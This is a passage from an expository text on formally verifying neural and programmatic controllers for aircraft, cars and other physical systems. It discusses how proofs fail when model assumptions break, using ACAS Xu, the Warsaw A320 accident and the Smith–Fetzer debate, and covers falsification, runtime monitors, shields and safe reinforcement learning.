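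The proved properties about an intruder directly ahead do not apply, because this intruder is behind the aircraft until the last second. A more general property, such as "if an intruder is approaching fast, advise a turn", would hold at all 54 decisions. But the closed-loop property, that the aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other at the same height, is still false.

Bak and Tran found other kinds of failure. In one encounter, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle for its direction jumps from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a network.

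They also proved that the rounded controller is safe against every intruder that meets the assumptions when the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The computer checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. As with a distilled tree, the proof does not cover the original networks, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounding as well. Bak and Tran note that a rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table, and think this could make it attractive for certification.

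### What rests on proof and what on simulation

Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that TCAS was mandatory on all large commercial aircraft, and Jeannin and colleagues had expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. *ACAS X*, from the computing centre MGHPCC, describes a family of systems: Xa for airliners, Xu and sXu for large and small unmanned aircraft, and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. The proofs and counterexamples above concern run 13 of Xa and an early prototype of Xu, so they do not settle whether later versions are safe.

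For Xa, the proofs establish which advisories are safe in an idealised encounter. Evidence about noisy sensors, turning aircraft and the complete system comes mainly from simulation, and MGHPCC reports billions of simulated flight hours. Simulations can include recorded flight paths and far more realistic behaviour than the proofs allow. But studies often measure success by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system, and Bak and Tran warn that this can hide collisions that the system causes. For example, if a system prevents 960 of 1,000 near-collisions and causes 10 new ones, the total still falls by 95%.

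Random simulation can also miss whole classes of failure. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the difference in height changes. In every near-collision, the aircraft with the system was flying at 343 ft/s or less. The backward analysis found a near-collision in which that aircraft was flying at 964 ft/s.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety proof for the simplest ACAS X model, in which the pilot reacts at once, from one formula for the safe region to the other. Jeannin and colleagues had first tried to prove the second formula safe directly and found this much harder. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks.

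## Situations the proof did not cover

Every controller eventually meets a situation that nobody tried during development. Some of these situations lie inside the model. The proof for the braking car covers every starting distance, so it covers a start from rest at 137.4 m even if nobody tested it. This is the clearest advantage of proof over testing. A cart-pole tree that fails from about one start in eight million can pass any ordinary test, but a sound verifier will not report it as safe.

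The model also leaves out situations such as a wet road or a van that starts to reverse. A safety theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, there is no collision". When an assumption is false, the theorem implies nothing about whether the car will stop in time.

### How a system can leave its model

The table gives one failure for each kind of assumption. In the four rows from "wrong parameter" to "other agents", the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its program receives a distance reading of 36.01 m, and it accelerates for the last permitted cycle before braking.

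| What goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start outside the initial set | A crate falls off a lorry and lands 30 m in front of the car, which is doing 20 m/s | The car brakes at once and hits the crate at 6.3 m/s |
| Disturbance beyond its bound | The proof for the heated room allows draughts of 0.2 degrees per step, but an open window removes 1 degree | The room cools from 20.1 °C to 18.1 °C, below the proved band |
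| Wrong parameter | The road is wet, and full braking gives 3 m/s² instead of 6 | The car hits the obstacle at 14.3 m/s |
| Missing physics | The brakes need 0.3 s to build up pressure | The car hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s |
| Misread sensors | The sensor reports 36.01 m when the true distance is 31.01 m | The car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s |
| Other agents | The obstacle is a parked van, which starts to reverse towards the car at 2 m/s | The car is still doing 7.2 m/s when they collide |
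| Wrong requirement | The car stops just short of the obstacle, on a railway crossing | The property d > 0 holds, and a train hits the car |

The categories depend on how the modeller wrote the equations. A model that allows any braking rate between 3 and 6 m/s² covers a wet road, and one that allows a van to reverse at up to 2 m/s covers a reversing van. Engineers can bring many situations into the model this way, but the controller then has to be more cautious all the time.

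Unlike in the other situations, a better model of the car does not help when the requirement is wrong, because the car already does exactly what the engineers asked for, as the proof shows.

### The wet road

The wet road shows how little has to change. The safe-distance formula permits one more cycle of acceleration at 20 m/s and 36.01 m. After that cycle, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 34.00 m left. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s², it needs exactly this distance to stop. On the wet road it needs

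20.2² / (2 × 3) = 68.0 m

The program commands full braking in every cycle from then on, as the proof requires. The speed at the obstacle is

√(20.2² − 2 × 3 × 34.00) = 14.3 m/s

or about 51 km/h. Every line of the proof is still correct. It describes a car whose speed falls by 0.6 m/s per cycle, while the speed of the real car falls by 0.3 m/s.

More generally, if the proof assumes a braking rate b and the road allows only b′, a car that has used its full allowance and starts to brake at speed v hits the obstacle at

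v·√(1 − b′/b)

A controller that brakes as late as its proof allows has no margin for error in the assumed numbers. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s. If they are only 1% weaker than assumed, it still hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Small errors matter more than one might expect because the impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall in braking.

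Using 3 m/s² in the program would repair this, but the car would then have to keep the longer distance of 70.02 m on dry roads as well. A car that estimates the grip of the road could use a higher value when the road is dry. The proof would then rely on the estimate, and a patch of ice beyond the next bend would make the estimate wrong.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft had been serviceable. Its software had delayed the braking as designed.

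An airliner that has just landed slows down with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), reverse thrust and wheel brakes. Because spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in the air, the A320's software allowed them only when its sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground:

- The spoilers extended if both main landing gear legs carried at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
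- Reverse thrust required the load on both legs.

The crew could not override these conditions.

Other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind near the runway, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that extra speed protects an aircraft against a sudden loss of airspeed. If the loss does not come, the wings carry the aircraft further along the runway. The pilots also banked slightly against the crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the crew believed that they had landed. The left leg made full contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The software released the spoilers and reverse thrust only after this contact. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

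The effect of the nine seconds can be estimated roughly. At first contact the aircraft was moving at 170 knots over the ground and had 2,030 m of runway left. At its later average deceleration of 2.1 m/s², it would have needed about 1,800 m to stop. But with its weight on one leg it could not have braked that hard at once, so it is uncertain whether earlier spoilers alone would have prevented the accident.

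Suppose engineers had proved that reverse thrust never operates unless both legs carry the required load. The proof would have been valid, and the property held throughout the accident. The intended requirement was that reverse thrust operate only on the ground, but a sensor cannot measure directly whether an aircraft has landed. The designers used load and wheel speed instead, and in a fast, banked landing on a wet runway these did not show that the aircraft was on the ground.

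Several other assumptions failed on the same day. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, and the manual had no landing distances for stronger tailwinds. The tyres also aquaplaned, meaning that water lifted them off the runway surface. Deceleration fell from about 2.6 m/s² to 1.4 m/s² in the last part of the run, which is a real example of a braking parameter being wrong.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew could have abandoned the landing. It said the design of the braking systems and gaps in the manual had also affected what the crew did. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override for the spoilers and reverse thrust. An override would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also let a crew deploy them by mistake in the air. Engineers have to weigh such risks when they write a requirement, and no verifier can do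 that for them.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in a 2020 column, quoted by egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The Warsaw accident supports a weaker claim, because the requirement was one of several causes.

### What a proof assumes about a camera

A closed-loop proof can leave out camera images by assuming a limit on the error of the neural network that interprets them. For single decisions, Marzari and colleagues describe the usual form. The proof considers every input in a small neighbourhood of a nominal one, and the size of the neighbourhood stands for sensor noise and errors in estimating the state. For the braking car, the assumption could be

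|reading − d| ≤ 0.5 m

in every cycle. Using this bound in a proof only takes a margin of 0.5 m, but establishing it is much harder.

Engineers can test the 0.5 m error bound on photographs for which they know the true distance. If none of 3,000 independent photographs gives a larger error, they can be 95% confident that the bound fails for at most 0.1% of images. But a car that takes ten readings per second takes 36,000 in an hour, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean 36 bad readings. One bad reading can cause a collision if it comes at the wrong moment. For example, if the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s, 34.00 m from an obstacle, and a false reading makes it accelerate for one more cycle, it hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s.

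The 0.1% figure also applies only to conditions like those in the photographs. If the engineers took them all on clear days, the test provides no evidence about fog. Errors tend to come in groups, because the low sun that spoils one image spoils the next fifty too. Averaging several readings therefore reduces the errors less than it would if they were independent.

Some perception errors have no sensible bound. If the network fails to detect the obstacle, the program has no distance to correct, so a margin of 10 m helps no more than one of 0.5 m. The proof must then assume that the network detects every obstacle within some range.

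A proof can also include the images themselves. In 2021, Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of a runway. They trained a second network to produce the camera image for a given position and heading, joined the two networks and verified the combination. Their proof starts from positions and headings, so it needs no separate bound on the perception error. But it covers only the images the second network can produce. If that network's training images included no snow on the runway, the images it produces will not include any either, and the verifier cannot detect the omission.

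A proof of local robustness does not cover fog, because fog changes most pixels by much more than such proofs allow. Engineers can test and sometimes narrow their assumptions about a camera, but they cannot currently prove those assumptions for every scene a car might encounter.

### Smith, Fetzer and the limits of proof

Critics raised the general problem long before anyone verified a learned controller. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the radar was detecting its own signals reflected off it. The officers in charge doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

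Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used the incident to argue that a correctness proof would not have helped. His argument has four steps:

1. A computer acts on a model of the world, and every model has to leave things out.
2. Its actions take place in the real world, with everything the model left out.
3. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both are written in terms of the model.
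4. The proof therefore cannot show that the model fits the world, and systems commonly fail because it does not.

Smith concluded that such proofs establish only "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions. He uses traffic lights to illustrate the missing connection between those descriptions and the world. Some lights detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, so a bicycle may never get a green light. He once saw the lights turn green for cross traffic while a tractor was still halfway across the junction, because the system's model did not include vehicles that slow.

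He uses a small program to show that the specification can also be wrong. The program must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Smith saw some value in proofs, because attempting one forces people to write down the model, and they often find mistakes in the process. But he called a proof at best added insurance, which cannot replace experience with the system in use.

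In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that proof cannot guarantee, even in theory, that a program will be completely reliable. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction alone because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people can predict its behaviour only from experience, which is never certain. He was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

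In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten researchers including Leveson accused Fetzer of attacking a claim that verification researchers did not make (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). Many verification papers, they said, carefully stated the limits of proof. They also pointed out that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had made the claim. He distinguished absolute verification, which is certain but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not certain.

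Other replies accepted the distinction but disputed its importance. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed several of them in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) argued that verification belongs with the physical sciences and aims at accurate predictions. An electronic gate can deviate from its logical description, but they considered the difference too small to matter. Dobson and Randell held that a proof is evidence that a program will run correctly but is not the reason it does.

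Barwise compared verification with the rest of applied mathematics. People can learn about a real object from a theorem about a model to the extent that the model fits the object, and they usually judge the fit by how accurate the model's predictions are. Barwise's name for mistaking a model for the thing itself was the "Fallacy of Identification". He saw no more reason to distrust a proof about a computer than a theorem about a bridge, if the evidence for both models was equally good. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work.

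In a later reply, *Fetzer* (2019), Ladkin notes that verification cannot be impossible, because any program meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the word "impossible", but Fetzer's main point was about predicting what a machine will do, and such a specification makes no prediction. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that produces signals in a computer. Paulson gives the most practical answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He says that programmers assume the compiler, the operating system and the hardware work, and that each assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a formal proof.

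Fetzer was right that no proof makes a physical system certain to work. But the same is true of every engineering calculation, so his argument gives no reason to prefer testing or any other method over proof. Smith's argument is more useful because it identifies where failures are likely to remain after a successful proof.

Barwise's reply works better for code than for controllers. Manufacturers design and test processors to match their logical description, and later work has extended proofs down to machine code, so less about compilers and rounding has to be taken on trust. A controller also depends on the weather and other drivers, which nobody designs to match a description. Barwise also expected roughly correct assumptions to give roughly correct conclusions, as long as the world is "continuous enough". This holds only weakly for the braking car, because brakes 1% weaker than assumed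 turn a safe stop into a collision at 2 m/s. The remedy is to prove the property for a wider range of values than anyone expects to need.

### Whether programs cope better than networks

Some kinds of controller may adapt better than others when they have to work outside their model. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar conditions among the known weaknesses of neural networks. Many researchers have hoped that short programs would do better, because they tend to contain a general rule.

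Inala and colleagues published influential evidence for this in 2020. Their programs are state machines, which switch between a few simple rules. In one task a car has to leave a tight parking space by driving forwards and backwards several times. A state machine can express this as "drive forwards until the front car is close, then reverse until the rear car is close, and repeat". The same program works in a tighter space that needs more repetitions than any space used in training. Inala and colleagues found that their programs generalised to tighter spaces and ordinary neural networks did not.

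*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) questions how much of the advantage comes from the form of the controller. The researchers revisited experiments from several earlier papers and changed how the networks were trained. They used simpler networks, gave them the same few inputs as the programs, and in some tasks changed the reward to favour caution, such as slower driving. The networks then performed as well as the programs in new conditions. The researchers still expect programs to have an advantage in tasks that need a real algorithm, such as one that has to keep a stack of unfinished jobs.

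The braking car suggests that a controller's inputs matter more than whether it is a program or a network. The rule "accelerate while d > 10, otherwise brake" is a very short program, but it crashes from 200 m because it does not use speed. A small network given only v²/(2d), the deceleration the car needs to stop in time, could learn to brake well before that number reaches 6, and would probably stop in time from 200 m.

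A readable program can also fail to generalise, as the SYMPOL tree that only followed the wall did. People can find such a flaw by reading the tree, but seldom by reading a network.

On the wet road, no form of controller has an advantage if its only inputs are distance and speed. At 20 m/s and 36.01 m, the readings are the same whether the road is wet or dry, so any controller without memory chooses the same action on both. To act differently, it needs another input, such as the measured deceleration or a water sensor. Evidence that programs generalise therefore cannot replace a proof with weaker assumptions, or tests on a real wet road.

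### Searching for failures

Falsification, the search for a run that violates the property, needs only a simulator. It can therefore handle plants that are too complicated for a verifier, including those for which nobody has usable equations. Most tools treat the search as an optimisation problem. They give each run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it does not. For the braking car, this could be the smallest gap during the run. The tool then changes the inputs to push the robustness below zero.

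Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a language model to choose the inputs. One of their examples is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, which must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is

ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

An input consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over 50 seconds. The search works as follows:

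1. The language model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier runs.
2. It proposes one set of ten numbers.
3. The simulator runs the car with these inputs.
4. A monitor computes ρ and the moment at which the run came closest to a violation, or violated the requirement most. If ρ is negative, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise the results go back to the language model.

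Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6, so ρ is about 0.4 and the requirement holds. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, so ρ is about −0.2 and the requirement fails. An ordinary optimiser is given ten unlabelled numbers and has to find by trial that raising the first seven makes the car faster, whereas a language model can infer this from the word "throttle".

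The researchers compared their tool with established falsifiers on 21 requirements from the ARCH-COMP competition. It needed the fewest simulations on average for 14 of them, and for six it typically found a violation on the first attempt. Needing fewer simulations is useful because each simulation of a complex plant can be slow. But the benchmarks are public, so the language models may have seen them or similar problems in training. An engineer's own plant, with less familiar signals, could be a harder test.

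Falsification can check whether a verifier's alarm is real, and it can also help before and after a proof. If the property is false, a quick search for a counterexample can avoid a long proof attempt. After a proof, a search can use a more detailed simulator than the proof's model and treat the proof's assumptions as additional inputs.

The braking car shows how this last use works. Suppose the simulator lets the car continue past the obstacle, so that the smallest gap can be negative. With every assumption met, a car that has used its full allowance has a smallest gap of zero. The search can then vary one assumption at a time:

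| Change to the simulator | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 5.94 m/s² instead of 6 | −0.3 m |
| Distance sensor reads 5 m too far | −5.0 m |
| Brakes start 0.3 s late | −6.1 m |
| Brakes deliver 3 m/s² | −34.0 m |

An engineer can see from such a table which assumptions need a margin first. A proof over a wider range of values can then show that the margin is large enough for every run, which the search alone cannot do.

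Smith's objection applies to simulation as much as to proof, since a simulator is also a model. A more detailed simulator may include wet roads and slow brakes, but only if somebody thought of them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to choose throttle and brake positions, but it could not have included a wet road because the simulator has no input for one. Finding conditions that nobody thought to include takes road tests, accident reports and experience with the system in use.

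## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

A runtime monitor is a program that checks some of the assumptions of a system's proof while the system is running. For example, if a car brakes fully for 0.1 s and its speed falls by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.6, its braking is weaker than the proof assumes. The monitor can detect this even if nobody thought of wet roads during development. It needs a fallback, which is an action or a second controller that takes over when a check fails.

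A complete cycle of monitoring has four steps:

1. Read the sensors to obtain the current state.
2. Test whether the model could have produced this state from the previous one, given the last action. If not, the proof no longer applies to this run, and the fallback takes over.
3. Predict where the main controller's proposed action could take the plant by the next decision.
4. If every predicted state lies in a proved invariant, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out the fallback's action.

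Steps 3 and 4 protect against controller errors. Only step 2 can reveal an error in the model, and many systems skip that step.

### Switching between two controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, combines a complicated, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module lets the complicated controller act as long as the simple one could still keep the plant safe afterwards. Otherwise it switches to the simple one.

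For the braking car, the complicated controller could be a neural network and the simple one could apply full braking. Suppose the car is 36.5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². One cycle later the car would be 34.49 m away at 20.2 m/s. It would need 34.00 m to stop from that speed, so the module allows the action. After a second cycle of acceleration it would be 32.46 m away at 20.4 m/s and would need 34.68 m, so the module brakes instead.

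The network can contain any number of mistakes, because safety depends only on the braking rule and the decision module. But the module must predict the next state correctly, finish its check in negligible time and run again within 0.1 s.

### The shield of Zhu and colleagues

A shield replaces individual actions and lets the network act again as soon as its proposals are acceptable. Zhu and colleagues build one from the verified program and barrier certificates that their search produces. In every step of 0.01 s, the shield does the following:

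1. It computes the next state from the current state and the network's action, using the model.
2. If a certificate covers that next state, it passes on the network's action.
3. Otherwise, it uses the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the plant in the covered region.

The prediction uses the same Euler steps as the proof and assumes the action stays constant during each step. The published algorithm also tests only one predicted state. If a gust of wind could push the plant into any of several states, the shield would have to test all of them.

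In the main example, Zhu and colleagues trained a network for a pendulum that may lean up to 90 degrees. They then tightened the limit to 30 degrees, as a self-balancing scooter might require, and computed a shield for the new limit. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times. With the shield, it never entered that region, and the shield replaced only 414 of the 5 million actions.

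The theorem predicts this result if the simulated pendulum follows the equations used in the proof, and the paper describes no difference between them. The experiment therefore tests the implementation and measures how often the shield has to act, but it provides no evidence about a real pendulum whose dynamics differ slightly from those equations.

The table shows four of the paper's 15 main benchmarks, again with 1,000 runs each. The shield prevented all the failures. "Steps to settle" is the average time the plant took to reach a steady state.

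| Plant | Failures of the network alone | Actions replaced | Extra running time | Steps to settle: network with shield | Steps to settle: program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, limit of 23° | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

An engineer might keep the network because the program alone settled more slowly than the shielded network on all 15 benchmarks. On cart-pole, the program took almost three times as long.

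A shield often has to act several times to prevent one failure. In the platoon, the network output another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the program had to correct it repeatedly until the cars reached a state the network could handle. On the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary.

More complicated certificates can cover a larger region, so the shield intervenes less, but they take longer to evaluate. For a self-driving car, raising the certificate's degree from 4 to 8 reduced the interventions from 128,851 to 123,671 and increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

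### Changed plants and recomputed shields

Zhu and colleagues claim that their method preserves safety even in "unanticipated or previously unobserved environments". To test this, they changed the plants after training the networks:

| Change | Failures of the network alone | Actions replaced by the new shield | Time to compute the new shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s |
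| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s |
| Self-driving car: an added obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s |

The new shields prevented the failures, but Zhu and colleagues had computed each one from a model that already included the change, such as the longer pole that the network had not been trained on. They do not report how the original shields performed on the changed plants, so their results do not show how a shield would handle an unanticipated change.

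The experiment supports the narrower claim that engineers can make an old network safe again in minutes if they know that the plant has changed and can measure the change. Training one of these networks took at least 25 minutes. Until the engineers install the new shield, however, the old one still predicts the motion of the old plant.

The method can also allow for disturbances within fixed bounds. Zhu and colleagues assume that a system can estimate these bounds accurately during operation by fitting a normal distribution to its observations. A normal distribution has no limits, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds it.

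### Learning behind a shield

A shield can also protect a plant while a network is still learning. But if the shield is very cautious, it keeps the network away from states where it could have learned something better. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, address this with Revel, which improves the shield as the network learns. The user supplies a first shield with a proof, and Revel then repeats three steps:

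1. Train a network to imitate the current shield.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield replacing any action that could be unsafe.
3. Distil the improved controller into a new shield and prove that shield safe.

The shields are piecewise linear rules. In the third step, Revel splits a region of the state space in two, fits a safe linear rule to each half, and keeps the split if the result imitates the improved controller more closely. Revel never has to verify a neural network, which would take too long to do repeatedly.

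During operation and training, the controller follows the rule

use f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, otherwise use g(s)

Here f is the network, g is the shield and φ is the shield's invariant. P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow when the controller takes action a with the plant in state s. Revel therefore tests every possible next state instead of a single predicted one.

Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with other methods on ten control problems. They report that Revel kept exploration safe in many cases where constrained policy optimisation, a learning method designed for safety, did not. It also found better controllers than a version with a fixed shield. But the plant model, P#, must be available as a formula from the start and include everything the real plant can do. Revel learns better shields for this model but does not correct the model.

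One mathematical analysis suggests that frequent interventions slow learning, because the network learns nothing useful from an action it did not choose. Other researchers have suggested penalising a learner whenever a safety check rejects its proposed action. Fulton and colleagues tried this with a system that learns from images, but its performance fell and the penalty did not guide it away from unsafe states.

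### Deriving a monitor from a verified model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) also tests whether the plant still behaves like the model, which the shields above do not. Its example is a water tank that holds at most m litres, currently contains x, and must never overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses a flow f, positive when the tank is filling and negative when it is draining. f may range from −1 litre per second to (m − x)/ε, the rate that would just fill the tank by the latest possible next decision.

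The monitor comes from a second proof about the same model:

1. After the safety proof, the method asks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. This is a diamond formula, ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺), where α is one pass through the control loop and the plus signs mark current values.
2. KeYmaera X simplifies the formula. For instance, it replaces the equation of motion with its solution.
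3. The prover cannot settle the remaining conditions in advance because they depend on sensor readings. These conditions are the monitor.

For the tank, they are

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where t⁺ is the time since the last decision. The computer on the tank only has to insert numbers. Suppose m is 10 litres, ε is 2 seconds and the tank contains 9 litres, so that the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses this flow, the tank should contain 9.5 litres after one second. A reading of 9.8 fails the test, perhaps because a valve is stuck, although the tank has not overflowed.

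Simpler monitors would react too late. A monitor that checks only the safety property, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, raises the alarm when the tank is already overflowing. A monitor that checks the invariant from the proof would be just as late, because for this tank the invariant and the safety property are the same.

If every pair of consecutive readings passes the test, and the first reading was a permitted start, the safety theorem applies to the run so far. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes this as a proof that engineers mostly complete in advance, with measurements supplying the last parts during operation. It says ModelPlex differs from Simplex in that its monitors come from the verified model, have their own correctness proof, and check the plant as well as the controller.

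The model monitor is the test of the last transition. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves, and would reject a flow of 0.8 litres per second in the example. A prediction monitor allows for a limited difference between the model and the real plant. If the real flow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the tank to 10.2 litres within two seconds, so the monitor rejects it but accepts a command of 0.4.

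The prediction assumes that the checks are at most ε seconds apart and that the difference between model and plant stays within its bound. Mitsch and Platzer note that no method can guarantee safety if the plant may deviate without limit between two readings.

The fallback must also be safe under the assumed difference. The tank has such a fallback, since draining at 1 litre per second lowers the level even with the error, but the braking car may not have one. At 20.2 m/s and 34.00 m from the obstacle, full braking keeps the car exactly on the edge of its invariant. If the brakes might be even 1% weaker than assumed, every available action, including full braking, fails the prediction test.

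### What a learner may do after the model fails

A monitor can detect that the model is wrong, but the system still has to choose its next action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) let a learner choose freely among the actions that a verified controller permits, as long as observations fit the model. When they stop fitting, the learner no longer optimises for efficiency and instead tries to return to states that the model describes.

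No proof covers that attempt. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that minimising the gap between prediction and observation seemed to work when errors were small and intermittent, but was not a particularly principled approach. They recommended that the system work out why its predictions failed, build a better model and derive a new controller with a new proof. Their experiments in this direction were exploratory.

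Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee by starting with several models, each with its own controller and safety proof. Engineers can create them by altering one model in standard ways, such as adding a disturbance or letting a fixed obstacle move, while software adapts the proof. In each cycle, the algorithm does three things:

1. It removes every model that cannot explain the last transition.
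2. It finds the actions that all the remaining models allow.
3. It lets an ordinary learning algorithm choose one of them.

Suppose the braking car has two models, one for a dry road, where it brakes at 6 m/s², and one for a wet road, where it brakes at 3 m/s². At 20 m/s and 69 m from the obstacle, the car could accelerate under the dry-road model, but under the wet-road model it would need 70.02 m to do so. The car therefore brakes. If its speed falls by 0.6 m/s in that cycle, the algorithm removes the wet-road model and the car may accelerate again. If its speed falls by 0.3 m/s, the algorithm removes the dry-road model and the car continues to use the longer wet-road distance.

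Accelerating would not have distinguished the two models, because they differ only in braking. A second version of the algorithm therefore favours safe actions that would rule out a model. The system can be less cautious as it eliminates more models.

In simulations of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor changed the effect of every acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the 2019 method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method.

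The safety theorem holds only if one of the initial models is accurate throughout the run. On ice that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the car's speed falls by 0.2 m/s in a cycle, and the algorithm removes both models. As published, it then permits every action, because no model is left to rule any out. An engineer would need to add a rule for this case, such as full braking, but would have no proof that it is enough.

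A plant that changes during the run also violates the theorem's assumption. If the car tests its brakes on a dry stretch, the algorithm discards the wet-road model and no longer has it when the car reaches a puddle. Fulton and Platzer describe a variant that restores all the models at the start of each subtask. They tested it with a car that first crosses a junction and then has to avoid a pedestrian. The variant helps only if the plant changes at the boundaries between subtasks.

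### Late alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor can detect a broken assumption as soon as it has a visible effect, but this can still be too late. On the wet road, the car that has used its full allowance starts to brake 34.00 m from the obstacle at 20.2 m/s. One 0.1 s cycle later, it is doing 19.9 m/s instead of the 19.6 m/s the model predicts, so the model monitor raises an alarm. But the car now needs 66.0 m to stop and has only 32.0 m left, and the fallback can't help because it is full braking, which the car is already applying.

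*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors, describes a similar limit. In the model, the fallback can recover from a violation if it acts when the violation starts, but the monitor can detect the violation only after it has observable physical effects. In the wet-road example, the car would have had to test its brakes earlier. A short test 100 m from the obstacle would have left enough room to stop, provided the road ahead was no more slippery than the stretch it tested.

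The monitor can miss small errors. If the brakes are 1% too weak, the car's speed differs from the model's prediction by only 0.006 m/s per cycle. If the speed sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s, the monitor must tolerate differences of that size to avoid constant false alarms. Every transition then passes, but the errors add up and the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer account for this by including the sensor error and the disturbance in the model before they prove it safe. The controller must then keep enough distance to allow for everything the monitor tolerates.

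Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a car usually can, and an inverted pendulum falls over if its controller switches off. In these cases an alarm can still warn a person or reduce the damage, but no proof shows that the system will avoid unsafe states.

A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the main controller. A wet road weakens the brakes whichever program controls them, and if a tank's inlet valve is stuck open, a command to close it has no effect. Engineers can prove the fallback safe under weaker assumptions, for example for any braking rate down to 3 m/s², and accept that it will intervene earlier. Sometimes they can choose a fallback that depends on different equipment, such as a drone's parachute, which still works when the motors fail but needs enough height to open.

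## What a proof adds to a claim of safety

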